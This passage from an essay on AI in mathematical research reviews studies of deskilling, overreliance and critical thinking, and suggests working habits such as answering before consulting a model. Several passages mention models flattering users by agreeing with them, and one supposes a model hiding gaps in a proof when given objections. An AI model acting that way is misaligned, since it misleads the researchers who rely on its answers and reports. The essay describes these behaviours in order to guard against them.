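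Cohn gives the example of Shinichi Mochizuki, who has written what he says is a proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Cohn hasn't studied it but supposes for the sake of argument that it is valid. It has still had much less impact than one would hope, because other mathematicians have not been able to fully understand it.

The Riemann hypothesis is a harder case for the rule. Levent Alpöge had not mastered large parts of the proof he released, so he could not have given the talk. If he had waited until he could, nobody else would have had the code to study, and they could not have started working on an exposition. Three days after the proof was certified, Sahay, Sawin and Silberman proposed an open collaboration, one of whose goals is a version that people can read. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), which reports this, calls the gap between the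 settled truth and the missing exposition an "understanding debt". Mathematicians can know that the hypothesis is true without the exposition, but they need it to apply the proof's methods to other problems.

Knowing that a result is true is also useful, even without understanding why. Mathematicians had proved many theorems that assumed the Riemann hypothesis, and all of them became unconditional when the proof was verified. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) argues that if a machine had produced a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990, mathematicians would still have had to discover everything that made the real proof important. That seems right, but it isn't a reason to keep such a proof secret. Opaque proofs may also be useful to physicists. *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026) proposes studying machine-generated proofs for physical insight,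 which might also lead to simpler proofs.

The papers that OpenAI released in October are a less flattering example. In *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, Calegari (2026) counts more than 700 of them and finds some tremendous ideas, but he calls the papers atrociously written and says that some are wrong. Tao's rule would have kept out many of the errors and many of the ideas, so readers would have had less sorting to do.

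*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* proposes a weaker and better rule, that *acceptance* should wait for the explanation. Authors could release a checked proof at once and say which parts nobody can yet explain. Journals and prize committees could then hold back full recognition until someone, not necessarily the original author, can explain them. Tao's rule is already close to this if he means only journal publication, but if he means any public release, it would keep true results from the people best able to make sense of them.

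### The case for discovery by any means

In *AI and Mathematics* (2026), on the site Proofs and Prompts, the Oxford mathematician András Juhász argues that the goal is to advance public knowledge and understanding, whoever or whatever makes the discoveries. He asks readers to imagine cancer researchers who could use AI to find a cure within weeks but insist that the understanding they gain from running experiments themselves is what really matters. He thinks that reserving mathematical problems for people is just as hard to defend if the problems are important. If they aren't, the public might wonder why it pays anyone to work on them.

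This is a strong argument against banning AI from certain problems, which is what Juhász has in mind, but a weaker one against asking for explanations. A cancer drug can cure patients even if nobody knows how it works, but most theorems in pure mathematics don't help anyone until someone understands them well enough to use them. Juhász partly allows for this by stressing that when a model produces a checkable proof that people can read, they can study and generalize its techniques. But an archive of 17 million lines without comments is hardly readable, even though it can be checked.

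He is right that a discovery is worth no less to the public when a machine makes it. Cohn says something similar about human rivals. He tried for years to solve a problem that Maryna Viazovska then solved, and he counts this as a win for everyone, himself included, because her solution opened up work that he could contribute to. He wants AI's solutions to open up such work too.

### What cannot be delegated

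Even someone who leaves all the discovering to models has to decide which discoveries to ask for. Braverman argues that this is a judgment about what people value, so they can't delegate it, and that they are entitled to change what they reward when proofs become easy to produce. If someone invented alchemy and the price of gold collapsed, he writes, nobody would accuse appraisers of moving the goalposts. A model may help people explore and evaluate questions, but it can't decide what matters to them.

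Braverman is right about the final standard, though people can delegate much of the choosing. A model may be better than Ines at identifying which of ten follow-up questions is likely to have an answer. It might even predict which answer she would enjoy most. But predicting her enjoyment depends on her views about what is interesting, which develop as she works. If she takes every question from the model and stops forming views of her own, the model can only extrapolate from what she used to care about.

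Choosing the next question well also takes understanding, so Ines's right to choose it does little for her if she can't follow a model's results. Cohn argues that people who lack crucial understanding can't work out what they need to know, and that the mathematical questions non-mathematicians ask are usually not the ones whose answers would help them most. Ines asked whether the number of pieces always doubles, but only someone who has seen the formula as a count of choices would think to ask what happens when the limit of four changes.

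People can also lose control of the research agenda without handing it to anyone. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* warns that research questions may get priority because machines can handle them, not because experts judge them to be deep. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), 25 Fields Medal winners complain that AI companies' push to solve problems as a benchmark harms mathematics. A researcher working alone can make the same mistake by always picking problems that a model could finish quickly.

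### Whether AI narrows what scientists study

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) conducted the largest study of this worry, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, which *Nature* published in 2026. They used a language model to search 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences for those that had used AI, and found about 311,000, or 0.75 percent. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations.

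To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues converted each paper into a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They took random batches of papers and measured how far each batch spread out. Batches of AI papers spread out 4.63 percent less than batches of other papers. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70 percent of about two hundred subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to cite one another, which suggests that researchers were working from the same popular result without building on each other's work.

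The most likely reason is that AI methods need data. Hao and colleagues found that AI research clusters where data are plentiful, and that this clustering is almost unrelated to a topic's funding priority or earlier impact. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena could then get less attention, because data on them are often scarce.

The study compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed. Adding a narrow set of papers to a broad one doesn't shrink the total range of topics. That range would shrink only if AI drew scientists away from topics they would otherwise have studied, and Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish cause and effect. Part of the gap in breadth might also come from wording, since papers that all mention neural networks may look more alike than their subjects are.

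The study also provides little evidence about joint theorizing. It leaves out mathematics and computer science, and most of its data come from the decades before chatbots, when using AI typically meant running a statistical method on a data set. Results for the years since 2023 point in the same direction, but Hao and colleagues call them preliminary. A language model doesn't need a large data set to discuss a question, so it might not draw people toward data-rich topics. It could still narrow their work by giving everyone the same suggestions.

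Some evidence suggests that models' ideas overlap. Requarth describes a study of more than 2,000 college admissions essays, in which each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional AI-generated one. The gap grew as the researchers analysed more essays. But the study compared essays by people with essays by models. Someone who develops a theory with a model also brings her own ideas, and may reject most of the model's suggestions.

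### A narrower group and a less capable person

People's ideas can become more alike without anyone becoming worse at thinking. Suppose there are ten ways to attack a problem and only one will work. If ten researchers each pick one at random, each has a 10 percent chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Now suppose they all follow the same model, which recommends the same approach to everyone and is right 20 percent of the time. Each researcher's chance doubles, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 65 to 20 percent.

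None of the ten has lost any skill, and each was sensible to take the advice. If they each agreed to try a different approach, one of them would be certain to succeed, without anyone first becoming a better thinker. Conversely, ten people who rely on ten very different models might produce a wide range of ideas and still be unable to judge any of them.

Hao and colleagues' figures on topics describe groups, so they are not evidence that AI makes individual scientists less capable. Their finding about junior scientists may matter more for that question. Teams that used AI averaged 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 on other teams. Juniors who worked with AI were more likely than others to go on to lead their own research, but if AI is why teams are smaller, fewer people are getting the chance to learn by taking part.

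## What reliance does to a person's own ability to judge

Even scientists who keep their places on a smaller team can miss the chance to learn if a model does the parts of the work they would have learned from.

Suppose Ines used to get 70 of 100 series right on her own. She then sends every series to a model for a year, and when she tries another 100 without it, she gets 60. She may have lost skill because she stopped practising, or she may know as much as before but give up after a minute on a series she would once have worked on for ten. Either way, the result may surprise her, because she had been counting the model's successes as her own. That mistake could keep her from noticing the decline, though it wouldn't lower her score.

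Researchers have tested all three possibilities, mostly in sessions of an hour or less and mostly on people who were not experts at the task.

### Practice that no longer happens

Help during practice can raise a person's performance without teaching her much. In a review of the evidence, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) explains that recalling facts, checking one's work and correcting mistakes make practice harder but are also part of how people learn. A tool that removes this effort may therefore remove some of the learning.

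In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 1,000 high-school students. The trial consisted of four 90-minute mathematics sessions in Turkey in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Fan reports that students who practised with GPT-4 did 48 percent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 percent worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided the harm. The trial provides good evidence about beginners but little about people who already know the material.

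In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested people who were closer to working researchers. The 52 participants were programmers, more than half with at least seven years' experience, and none had used the software library the tasks required. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half of them could consult GPT-4o, which could write the complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the others averaged 67 percent. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

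The gap was widest on quiz questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and fixed them on their own, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. The result matters for experts who theorize, because a researcher who borrows a lemma from another field is a beginner in that field. But people took the quiz right after the tasks, so it shows what they failed to learn in about an hour and doesn't show whether they lost skills they already had.

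People can also fail to understand work they have just produced. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, gave 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a small game as a web page. Some had an agent that edited their code directly. Others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The agent users produced programs that met more of the requirements, but they did much worse on questions about what their own code contained and how it worked. Among students with the agent, those with weaker backgrounds produced programs as accurate as the stronger students' but understood them less well. Someone who puts a model's proof in a paper and can't answer questions about it is in a similar position.

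Not every trial has shown harm. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, described by Fan, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain went mainly to people who had asked for explanations of concepts, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access. But in a trial by Barcaui with 120 participants, people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the control group on a surprise test 45 days later. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on how much of the thinking people stop doing.

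In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) tried to test that idea by deducting points for help. They asked 124 graduates to arrange six objects in order using five clues. In the 20-minute middle phase, two of the three groups could give up a fraction of a point to have a simulated AI reveal where one object belonged. The table shows how much each group's speed improved between the first phase and the last, when nobody had help.

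| Help in the middle phase | Gain in correctly placed objects per minute |
|---|---|
| **None** | 1.95 |
| **Expensive** | 1.66 |
| **Cheap** | 1.32 |

The gains are in the order we would expect if help displaces practice, but the evidence is weak. The difference in gains between cheap help and no help passed only a lenient statistical test (one-sided, p < 0.10), and the groups were equally accurate in the last phase. Participants who spent more of the middle phase working alone improved more, while the number of times they asked for help made no difference. But they chose how long to work alone, and more motivated people may have chosen to work longer. The study was also short, with a median of 56 minutes, and its help button revealed part of an answer, which makes it a poor stand-in for a model that can explain one.

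### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. A randomly chosen group could consult GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The model already had each solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and both groups did the same last three problems alone.

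Participants could skip any problem. Wrong answers cost them nothing and their pay didn't depend on right ones, so Liu and colleagues treat a skip as a sign of giving up. The second experiment repeated the first with better controls, and the third used reading comprehension. These are the results for the final problems, which everyone did without AI:

| Experiment | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
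|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Fractions** | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| **2. Fractions, better controlled** | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| **3. Reading** | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues wanted only people who could do basic fractions, so besides those who failed an attention check, they excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But a person in the AI group who couldn't subtract fractions could pass this test by copying the model's answers. They excluded 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, so they compared a control group without its weakest members to an AI group that still had most of them. If everyone they excluded would have scored zero on the final problems, putting them back would give averages of 55 percent for the AI group and 54 percent for the control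 group. That assumption is extreme, but the calculation shows that the first experiment proves little on its own.

In the second experiment, everyone worked on three easy problems before the AI appeared, and Liu and colleagues used the results to exclude 12 to 13 percent of each group. They also gave the control group a sidebar with solutions that both groups had already seen, so that both groups would lose a sidebar before the final problems. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6 but was still statistically significant (p = 0.019), while the gap in skipped problems was not significant (p = 0.24).

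The experiments provide stronger evidence for a drop in unaided performance than for a loss of persistence. The best evidence that people give up sooner is the significant gap in skipping in the third experiment, but this was measured on three questions per person, and Liu and colleagues counted any answer that took under five seconds as a skip. Giving up may still explain a good part of the drop in performance, since skipped problems also count as unsolved, and the gap in skipping was about half as large as the gap in solving in the second and third experiments.

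The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for answers. In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly used the model that way, and they solved 65 percent of the final problems. People who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, close to the control group's 77. Liu and colleagues did not randomize how people used the model, so this result doesn't show that hints are harmless. The 12 percent of the AI group who said they hadn't used the model at all solved 89 percent, well above the control group, although neither group had any help from AI. These people were probably more able or more motivated in ways that three easy problems didn't reveal. The same could be true of the people who asked for hints.

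Liu and colleagues suggest that people who have just seen a model finish in seconds find their own work slow and tiring by comparison. If so, the effect might wear off after an hour of working alone, or it might build up in someone who uses a model every day. The experiments don't show which, because each took about 15 minutes and tested people immediately. The participants also had no reason to care about the fractions. A mathematician who has wanted a proof for years has much more reason to persist, so the experiments are weak evidence about experts.

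### Counting the model's ability as one's own

People usually learn how good they are at something from the quality of what they produce. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out that AI makes that quality an unreliable guide to skill, since a novice can now produce what an expert would.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had 246 people use AI on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* reports that participants scored about 3 points above the norm for people without AI but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that the researchers had promised extra pay for accurate self-assessments, and that most participants rarely prompted the model more than once per question. Without AI, the weakest performers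 typically overestimate themselves the most. With AI, this pattern weakened or disappeared, so a higher score no longer reliably indicated better self-assessment.

These participants were estimating the score they had achieved *with* the model. Someone could overrate that score and still know that she couldn't have solved the problems alone. Wu and colleagues come closer to measuring the mistake that Ines might make. They predicted each person's final unaided speed from her speed when help was available. The predictions were too high on average for people who had asked for help, and too low for the others. Anyone who judged Ines by her work with a model, including Ines, could overestimate her in the same way. But the predictions came from a statistical formula, so they don't show what the participants believed.

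Two of the programming studies suggest that people notice when they learn less with AI. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the programmers who worked without AI reported learning more than the AI group did, and they were right. The students in Balepur and colleagues' study said they understood their code less well with the agent but preferred it because it was quick and easy to use. People who know they are learning less may therefore still not change how they work.

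People may underestimate how much they will rely on AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use AI for 33 percent of a set of tasks, but people given the choice used it for 47 percent. For the easy versions, such as adding 27 and 56, the figures were 20 and 38 percent, and there was no evidence that AI saved time or effort. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that the effect in its title occurs even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. This would harm research, because someone who doesn't admit a gap in her knowledge has no reason to investigate it.

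### Spotting false claims and weak arguments

The most important question for joint theorizing is whether reliance weakens a person's ability to evaluate what a model produces. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news headlines and pictures were real or fake. In each session, participants judged some items alone, discussed them with GPT-4o, which argued for the correct verdict, and then judged new items without it. The researchers had removed the items that the model got wrong.

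The discussions improved accuracy by an average of 21 percent. But participants' accuracy on new items right after the discussions was 15.3 percent lower in week 4 than in week 0. Rani and colleagues conclude that AI may degrade people's ability to detect misinformation in the long term. That goes too far, because accuracy *before* the discussions is the better measure of a lasting ability, and it did not change significantly. The drop in accuracy after the discussions could come from tiredness, or from people trying less hard once they have had help. Everyone in the study used the AI, so there was no comparison group.

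The study better supports its more modest claim that the discussions built no lasting skill. Over a month, people heard correct verdicts and the reasons for them, but got no better at reaching correct verdicts themselves. A theorist could likewise listen to a model's good criticisms of her arguments without getting better at criticizing them herself.

The reading experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closer to testing how people evaluate arguments. One question paired a text about a simulation in which new bus lanes slowed commuters in the first year with a second text arguing that such delays fade as people adapt. Participants had to choose the reply to the first text that best fit the second text's argument. After AI help with five such questions, they answered 76 percent of the next three correctly, compared with 89 percent in the control group. However, they only had to recognize an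 objection among four options, which is easier than thinking of one.

*Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* (2025) directly tested how well people detect fallacies. Their accuracy fell by 5.5 percent, in relative terms, when a model had rewritten the arguments to be more emotional. This result concerns how an argument's wording affects its readers, and it doesn't show what years of relying on a model would do to them.

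A better test would ask researchers to find errors planted in proofs or arguments, before and after a year in which half of them worked without models. It would be expensive, and it might be hard to find volunteers for the half without models. It might be just as hard to keep those volunteers from using them. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 percent of the group without AI used it anyway.

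### Whether trained experts lose skill

The best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill they already have comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and the date of an examination determined whether the system was on.

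The study compared only examinations without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. The decline remained when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This result is worrying because doctors found adenomas in a fifth fewer patients. But the researchers compared two periods, not two randomly chosen groups of doctors. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists changes in the mix of patients, seasonal variation and longer trends as other possible explanations. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) reports that Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

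Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such decline in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients in the first phase and 27.2 percent in the last. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9 percent of patients in the first phase and 36.3 percent in the last. Neither change was statistically significant once the analysis allowed for differences between doctors.

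Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland may have been temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. In an earlier study they cite, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the AI was on. A habit of looking around less could carry over from one day to the next, then fade once doctors stop using the AI.

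However, the Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a real loss, because its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The AI also hadn't helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it much. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI did not decline, which an editorial titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomed as reassuring. But the doctors also gained experience over those three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

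The colonoscopy studies involve quick visual judgments, whereas a theorist can reread an argument for a week. They are most relevant to her if the problem is attention. Someone who expects a model to point out any bad step may read less closely, even when working without one. We don't know whether this happens to people who theorize. Fan found no study of meaningful scale that links individuals' use of a general-purpose assistant to their own later unaided performance, and concluded that the evidence supports no claim about whole populations in either direction.

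### The comparison with calculators

Someone could accept this evidence and still see no reason to worry, because people have always given up skills to tools. Few people can extract a square root by hand, and few mind, because a calculator does it faster and more accurately. A calculator would also have solved Liu and colleagues' fraction problems. If a model is always available, it may not matter much what people can do without one, and they can spend the time they save on something more interesting.

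Liu and colleagues reply that people need fractions to learn algebra, so losing skill with fractions also affects whatever builds on it. This is a good reason to make children practise fractions, but it has less force for adults who learned algebra long ago, as many of the participants presumably had.

There are better reasons to doubt the comparison. A calculator multiplies 83 by 97, but the user has to decide that multiplication is the right operation and what the result means. A model can make those decisions as well. Fan argues that earlier technologies took over simpler mental work and that schools responded by teaching the more demanding work that machines couldn't do. In 574,740 student conversations with Anthropic's Claude, however, students most often delegated creating (39.8 percent) and analysing (30.2 percent), which are among the most demanding kinds of mental work. It therefore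 isn't obvious what schools should teach next. The figures do not show that the students had lost the ability to create or analyse.

Calculator errors can also be easier to catch than errors in a model's argument. If Ines mistypes a digit and the calculator shows 80,510, she can catch the mistake by estimating that the answer should be near 80 × 100, or 8,000, even though she can't multiply quickly in her head. There may be no such shortcut for checking a model's argument, and finding a flaw in it can take much the same skill as constructing it.

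So the objection is right about many skills, but each skill has to be judged separately. Giving up long multiplication is harmless as long as people can still estimate. If they gave up both, they would have to accept whatever number the calculator showed.

### Which skills supervision needs

A skill is safe to give up if a person without it could still tell when the tool had failed, or could rely on an independent check to detect the failure. Shen and Tamkin sort programming skills in roughly this way. They expect that remembering a command's exact syntax will matter less as AI writes more code. Supervising AI still requires people to read code, find errors in it and understand the concepts behind it.

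Mathematicians can make a similar division. If Lean has accepted a formal version of a proof, nobody needs to be good at checking routine algebra line by line, but someone still needs to notice if the formal statement has its quantifiers in the wrong order. When no program can check an argument, a mathematician also needs to find the step that the rest depends on and think of possible counterexamples. If she wants to use her disagreements with a model to find its errors, her own accuracy has to stay well above chance.

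People may acquire the skills they need to judge a model's work by practising the skills they could delegate to it. Suppose Ines gets an argument from a model that a series converges because its terms shrink toward zero. She can reject it immediately if she remembers that 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … diverges. She doesn't need to be fast at testing series, but people usually learn such examples by testing a lot of them. Similarly, the participants in Shen and Tamkin's study who worked without AI got better at finding errors by writing code and making mistakes, although they might later delegate writing code.

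If supervision does depend on this kind of practice, the people who learned their subjects before models were any good will supervise them best, and their successors will have trouble taking over. Consistent with this worry, students in Balepur and colleagues' study who already knew more about web programming understood the code better, even when an agent had written it. But teachers might find a way to teach supervision directly, for instance by having students look for errors in model-written proofs from the start. None of these studies lasted long enough to compare these two ways of learning to supervise.

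Not everyone needs every skill. Hardwig's 99 physicists divided theirs up, and a research group could do the same, with one member who can still check the analysis by hand. Ines could then give up that skill without much risk, as long as her colleague still has it.

The problem affects older people too. Fan stresses that a person can be an expert in one domain while still forming her abilities in another. A number theorist risks very little by asking a model to do a kind of integral she has done a thousand times. But when a problem requires geometry she is still learning, the work she hands over may be the practice she needs to judge the answer.

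## Working methods and model designs that keep the person judging

The simplest way to keep practising is to try a problem before asking a model about it. Etingof (2026), in *Use of AI in mathematical research*, gives beginners this advice and also suggests asking for hints before full solutions. His main rule is that people should keep up with the mathematics in anything they discuss with a model, so that they can explain on the spot every step they use.

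Parts of the May 2026 guide are already out of date. Etingof wrote that models were not as good at really original mathematics as at established arguments, and within months they had solved dozens of open problems. But his advice to try first doesn't depend on models being weak, because Ines needs her own opinion to notice when even a very good model is wrong.

No single habit protects against everything that can go wrong. For instance, if a person writes down her answer before asking the model, her answer is independent of the model's, but the model may still flatter her once she shares it.

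### Forming an answer before seeing the model's

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. One mental shortcut involved is anchoring on the first suggestion. To avoid this, a researcher can write down her answer, main reason and confidence before asking an AI, and keep all three out of her question. She can't then adjust this record to fit the reply, and she can use it later to score her calibration.

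The best-known trial of such measures, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), predates current chatbots. It studied "cognitive forcing", meaning designs that interrupt a quick judgment and make people think. The 199 participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs required participants to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

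When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient 8 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for people with a forcing design and 49 percent for people with no AI. The forcing designs therefore recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. None of the three did significantly better than the others, so the trial doesn't show that answering first works better than a short wait.

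Over all the questions, forcing made almost no difference (57 percent correct, compared with 56). If it helped when the AI was wrong, it probably hurt when the AI was right, where the averages imply a drop from about 72 to 67 percent. That drop may be noise, but if it is real, the same gains and losses would lower people's accuracy by two or three points with an AI that errs only one time in ten. Ines can avoid this loss by using her written answer to decide what to check, rather than as a reason to resist the model's answer.

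Answering first also takes time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people read a set of conflicting documents and wrote an essay defending a decision. They had 10 or 30 minutes and could use a chatbot in the first third of that time, throughout, in the last third, or never. The table shows their average essay scores, which depended mainly on how many valid arguments each essay made.

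| Access to the chatbot | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| **First third** | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| **Throughout** | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| **Last third** | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| **Never** | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had to start alone and got the chatbot late did worst, and their results were significantly worse than those of people who had it from the start. With 30 minutes the order reversed, but no two groups differed by a statistically significant amount. There is much stronger evidence that the best time for access depends on how long people have (p < 0.001).

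Late access didn't raise the 30-minute scores above those of people who never had the chatbot, but it did make the essays less one-sided without reducing the number of arguments. People who had worked alone for 20 minutes seem to have used the chatbot to find points against their own position, which is a good use for it in theorizing too. Participants' ratings of their own critical thinking barely differed between groups, so they probably couldn't have told which arrangement suited them.

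Other trials are less encouraging. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), participants read a conversation and a document and then wrote a reply. Those who had to write their own reply first relied less on the AI's reply, but this did not offset the harm from its made-up content. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which none of three forcing measures reduced bias from the AI's recommendations. *Who Does What?* mentions research in which forcing made automation bias worse.

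The results are probably mixed because a person's first answer is useful only if they had some chance of getting it right. Half of the people without AI could find the starchy ingredient, but someone who can't assess a patient's risk of violence has little to compare the AI's answer with, however long she has to wait for it.

### Asking for objections instead of a verdict

Researchers can also guard against flattery by asking a model to look for errors. If Ines asks "Is my theorem right?", a model that tends to agree with her may say yes for that reason alone. She can instead ask for the smallest case in which the theorem might fail, or for the step most likely to be wrong. She can check a counterexample herself, and a valid one refutes the theorem regardless of why the model produced it.

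For an overall opinion, she should open a new conversation with memory and personalization turned off, and submit the work without saying whose it is. She should decide beforehand how much weight to give the reply. Otherwise she may accept a favourable reply as decisive and dismiss a critical one as superficial. If the reply is critical, she shouldn't ask the original conversation to rebut it, since everything in that conversation's history favours the idea. Allan Brooks got his first useful answer by asking another model a neutral question in a new chat.

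Etingof recommends that a user have a model's proof checked before she reads it. She gives the proof to a second model (or the same one again), says that she is sceptical, and asks for errors. She returns any objections to the first model and repeats the process until the first model gives up or both agree that the proof is correct. She reads the proof only after this check, which can save her hours of reading bad proofs.

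A second model's check can't replace a person's own reading of a proof, as Etingof stresses. Suppose 70 percent of the first model's attempts are sound, and the second model passes all of those and 40 percent of the flawed ones. If every rejected proof leads to a new attempt of the same quality, about 85 percent of the proofs that eventually pass will be sound. More rounds let more proofs pass but don't raise that percentage, because the second model keeps missing the same kinds of error. The percentage could even fall if the first model responds to objections by hiding gaps instead of repairing them.

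Announcing scepticism has a drawback too, since a model that agrees with enthusiastic users may also agree with sceptical ones. Ines can test for this by submitting two versions of her argument in separate conversations, one with an error she has planted. If the model rejects both or approves both, she learns nothing from its verdict. If it finds the planted error and raises no serious objection to the other version, she has a little evidence that the other version is sound.

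### Models designed to argue back

A developer could build this habit into the system. In *When Trust is Zero Sum*, Malone, Afroogh and colleagues (2024) propose that an AI working alongside a professional should sometimes not make recommendations of its own. A doctor would first reach a diagnosis, and the AI would then look for counterevidence, suggest other explanations of the symptoms, or make the best case for a rival diagnosis. After several rounds, the doctor would decide.

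In "adversarial collaboration", an AI tests a person's reasoning and leaves the judgment to that person. Its proponents take the term from Daniel Kahneman, who used it for rival scientists designing an experiment together. Their main concern is the dignity of workers. If a doctor and an AI recommend incompatible treatments, the patient can follow only one, so trusting the AI means trusting the doctor less. If the AI only tests the doctor's reasoning, the patient can trust it without trusting her less. The doctor still makes the judgment, and the AI's scrutiny shows that her reasons are worth taking seriously.

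Malone and colleagues did not test the design, and they accept that it isn't right for every job. They think a more ordinary collaboration may be better for deciding whether a tumour is cancerous, where getting the right answer matters most. For a radio DJ, they would rather protect the person's judgment, because a slightly worse playlist does little harm.

The design is also harder to apply when the model knows more than the person. On Ines's series, a model that objects only when it disagrees reveals its answer by objecting, so she might as well have asked for it. A model that objects every time avoids this, but it could talk her out of right answers, because she will sometimes be unable to refute a bad objection. An objection to a proof is more useful than an objection to a bare answer, since it identifies a step she can examine. For joint theorizing, the best version of the proposal is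 probably a critic she can consult about any argument, including the model's own.

### Interrupting the acceptance of long outputs

Even without flattery, people can also accept a long answer because it looks orderly. This problem is growing with agents, which often present a plan, carry it out and return a finished draft. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), earlier research found that questions that prompt people to reason about a model's answer can help them spot flawed claims.

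A larger test of such questions found less benefit. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before giving their verdict, one group had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and a third did both.

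The people who looked for assumptions accepted flawed drafts least often, and those who considered changes accepted them most often, a significant difference. But neither group differed significantly from a control group with no extra questions, the comparison that matters when deciding whether to add them. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues found that the assumptions group's odds of a correct verdict were less than half the control group's. They still recommend questions about assumptions for reducing overreliance. Their data support choosing these questions over questions about changes, but not adding them where there would otherwise be no questions.

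Participants rated the two sets of questions together as more helpful than either set alone, but the combination didn't make their verdicts significantly more accurate. A developer who chose among these designs by asking users which one helped could easily pick the wrong one.

Making answers easier to check may be more effective. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies, with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Ines can often make checking easier herself. Etingof suggests asking for a worked example separately from the general case, because an example is easier to check and the output is more likely to be useful. For a computation, he recommends running the model's code on simple inputs whose answers the user already knows.

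### Hints, and restating the argument alone

A user who catches every error in a model's solutions may still learn little from them. Etingof compares having a model do one's assigned exercises to training for a marathon on a motorcycle. In the Turkish trial, hints did less harm than full answers, probably because hints leave more of the work to the student. Zhi and colleagues cite a study of mathematics students by Kumar and others, in which a model's explanations helped most when students had attempted the problems first.

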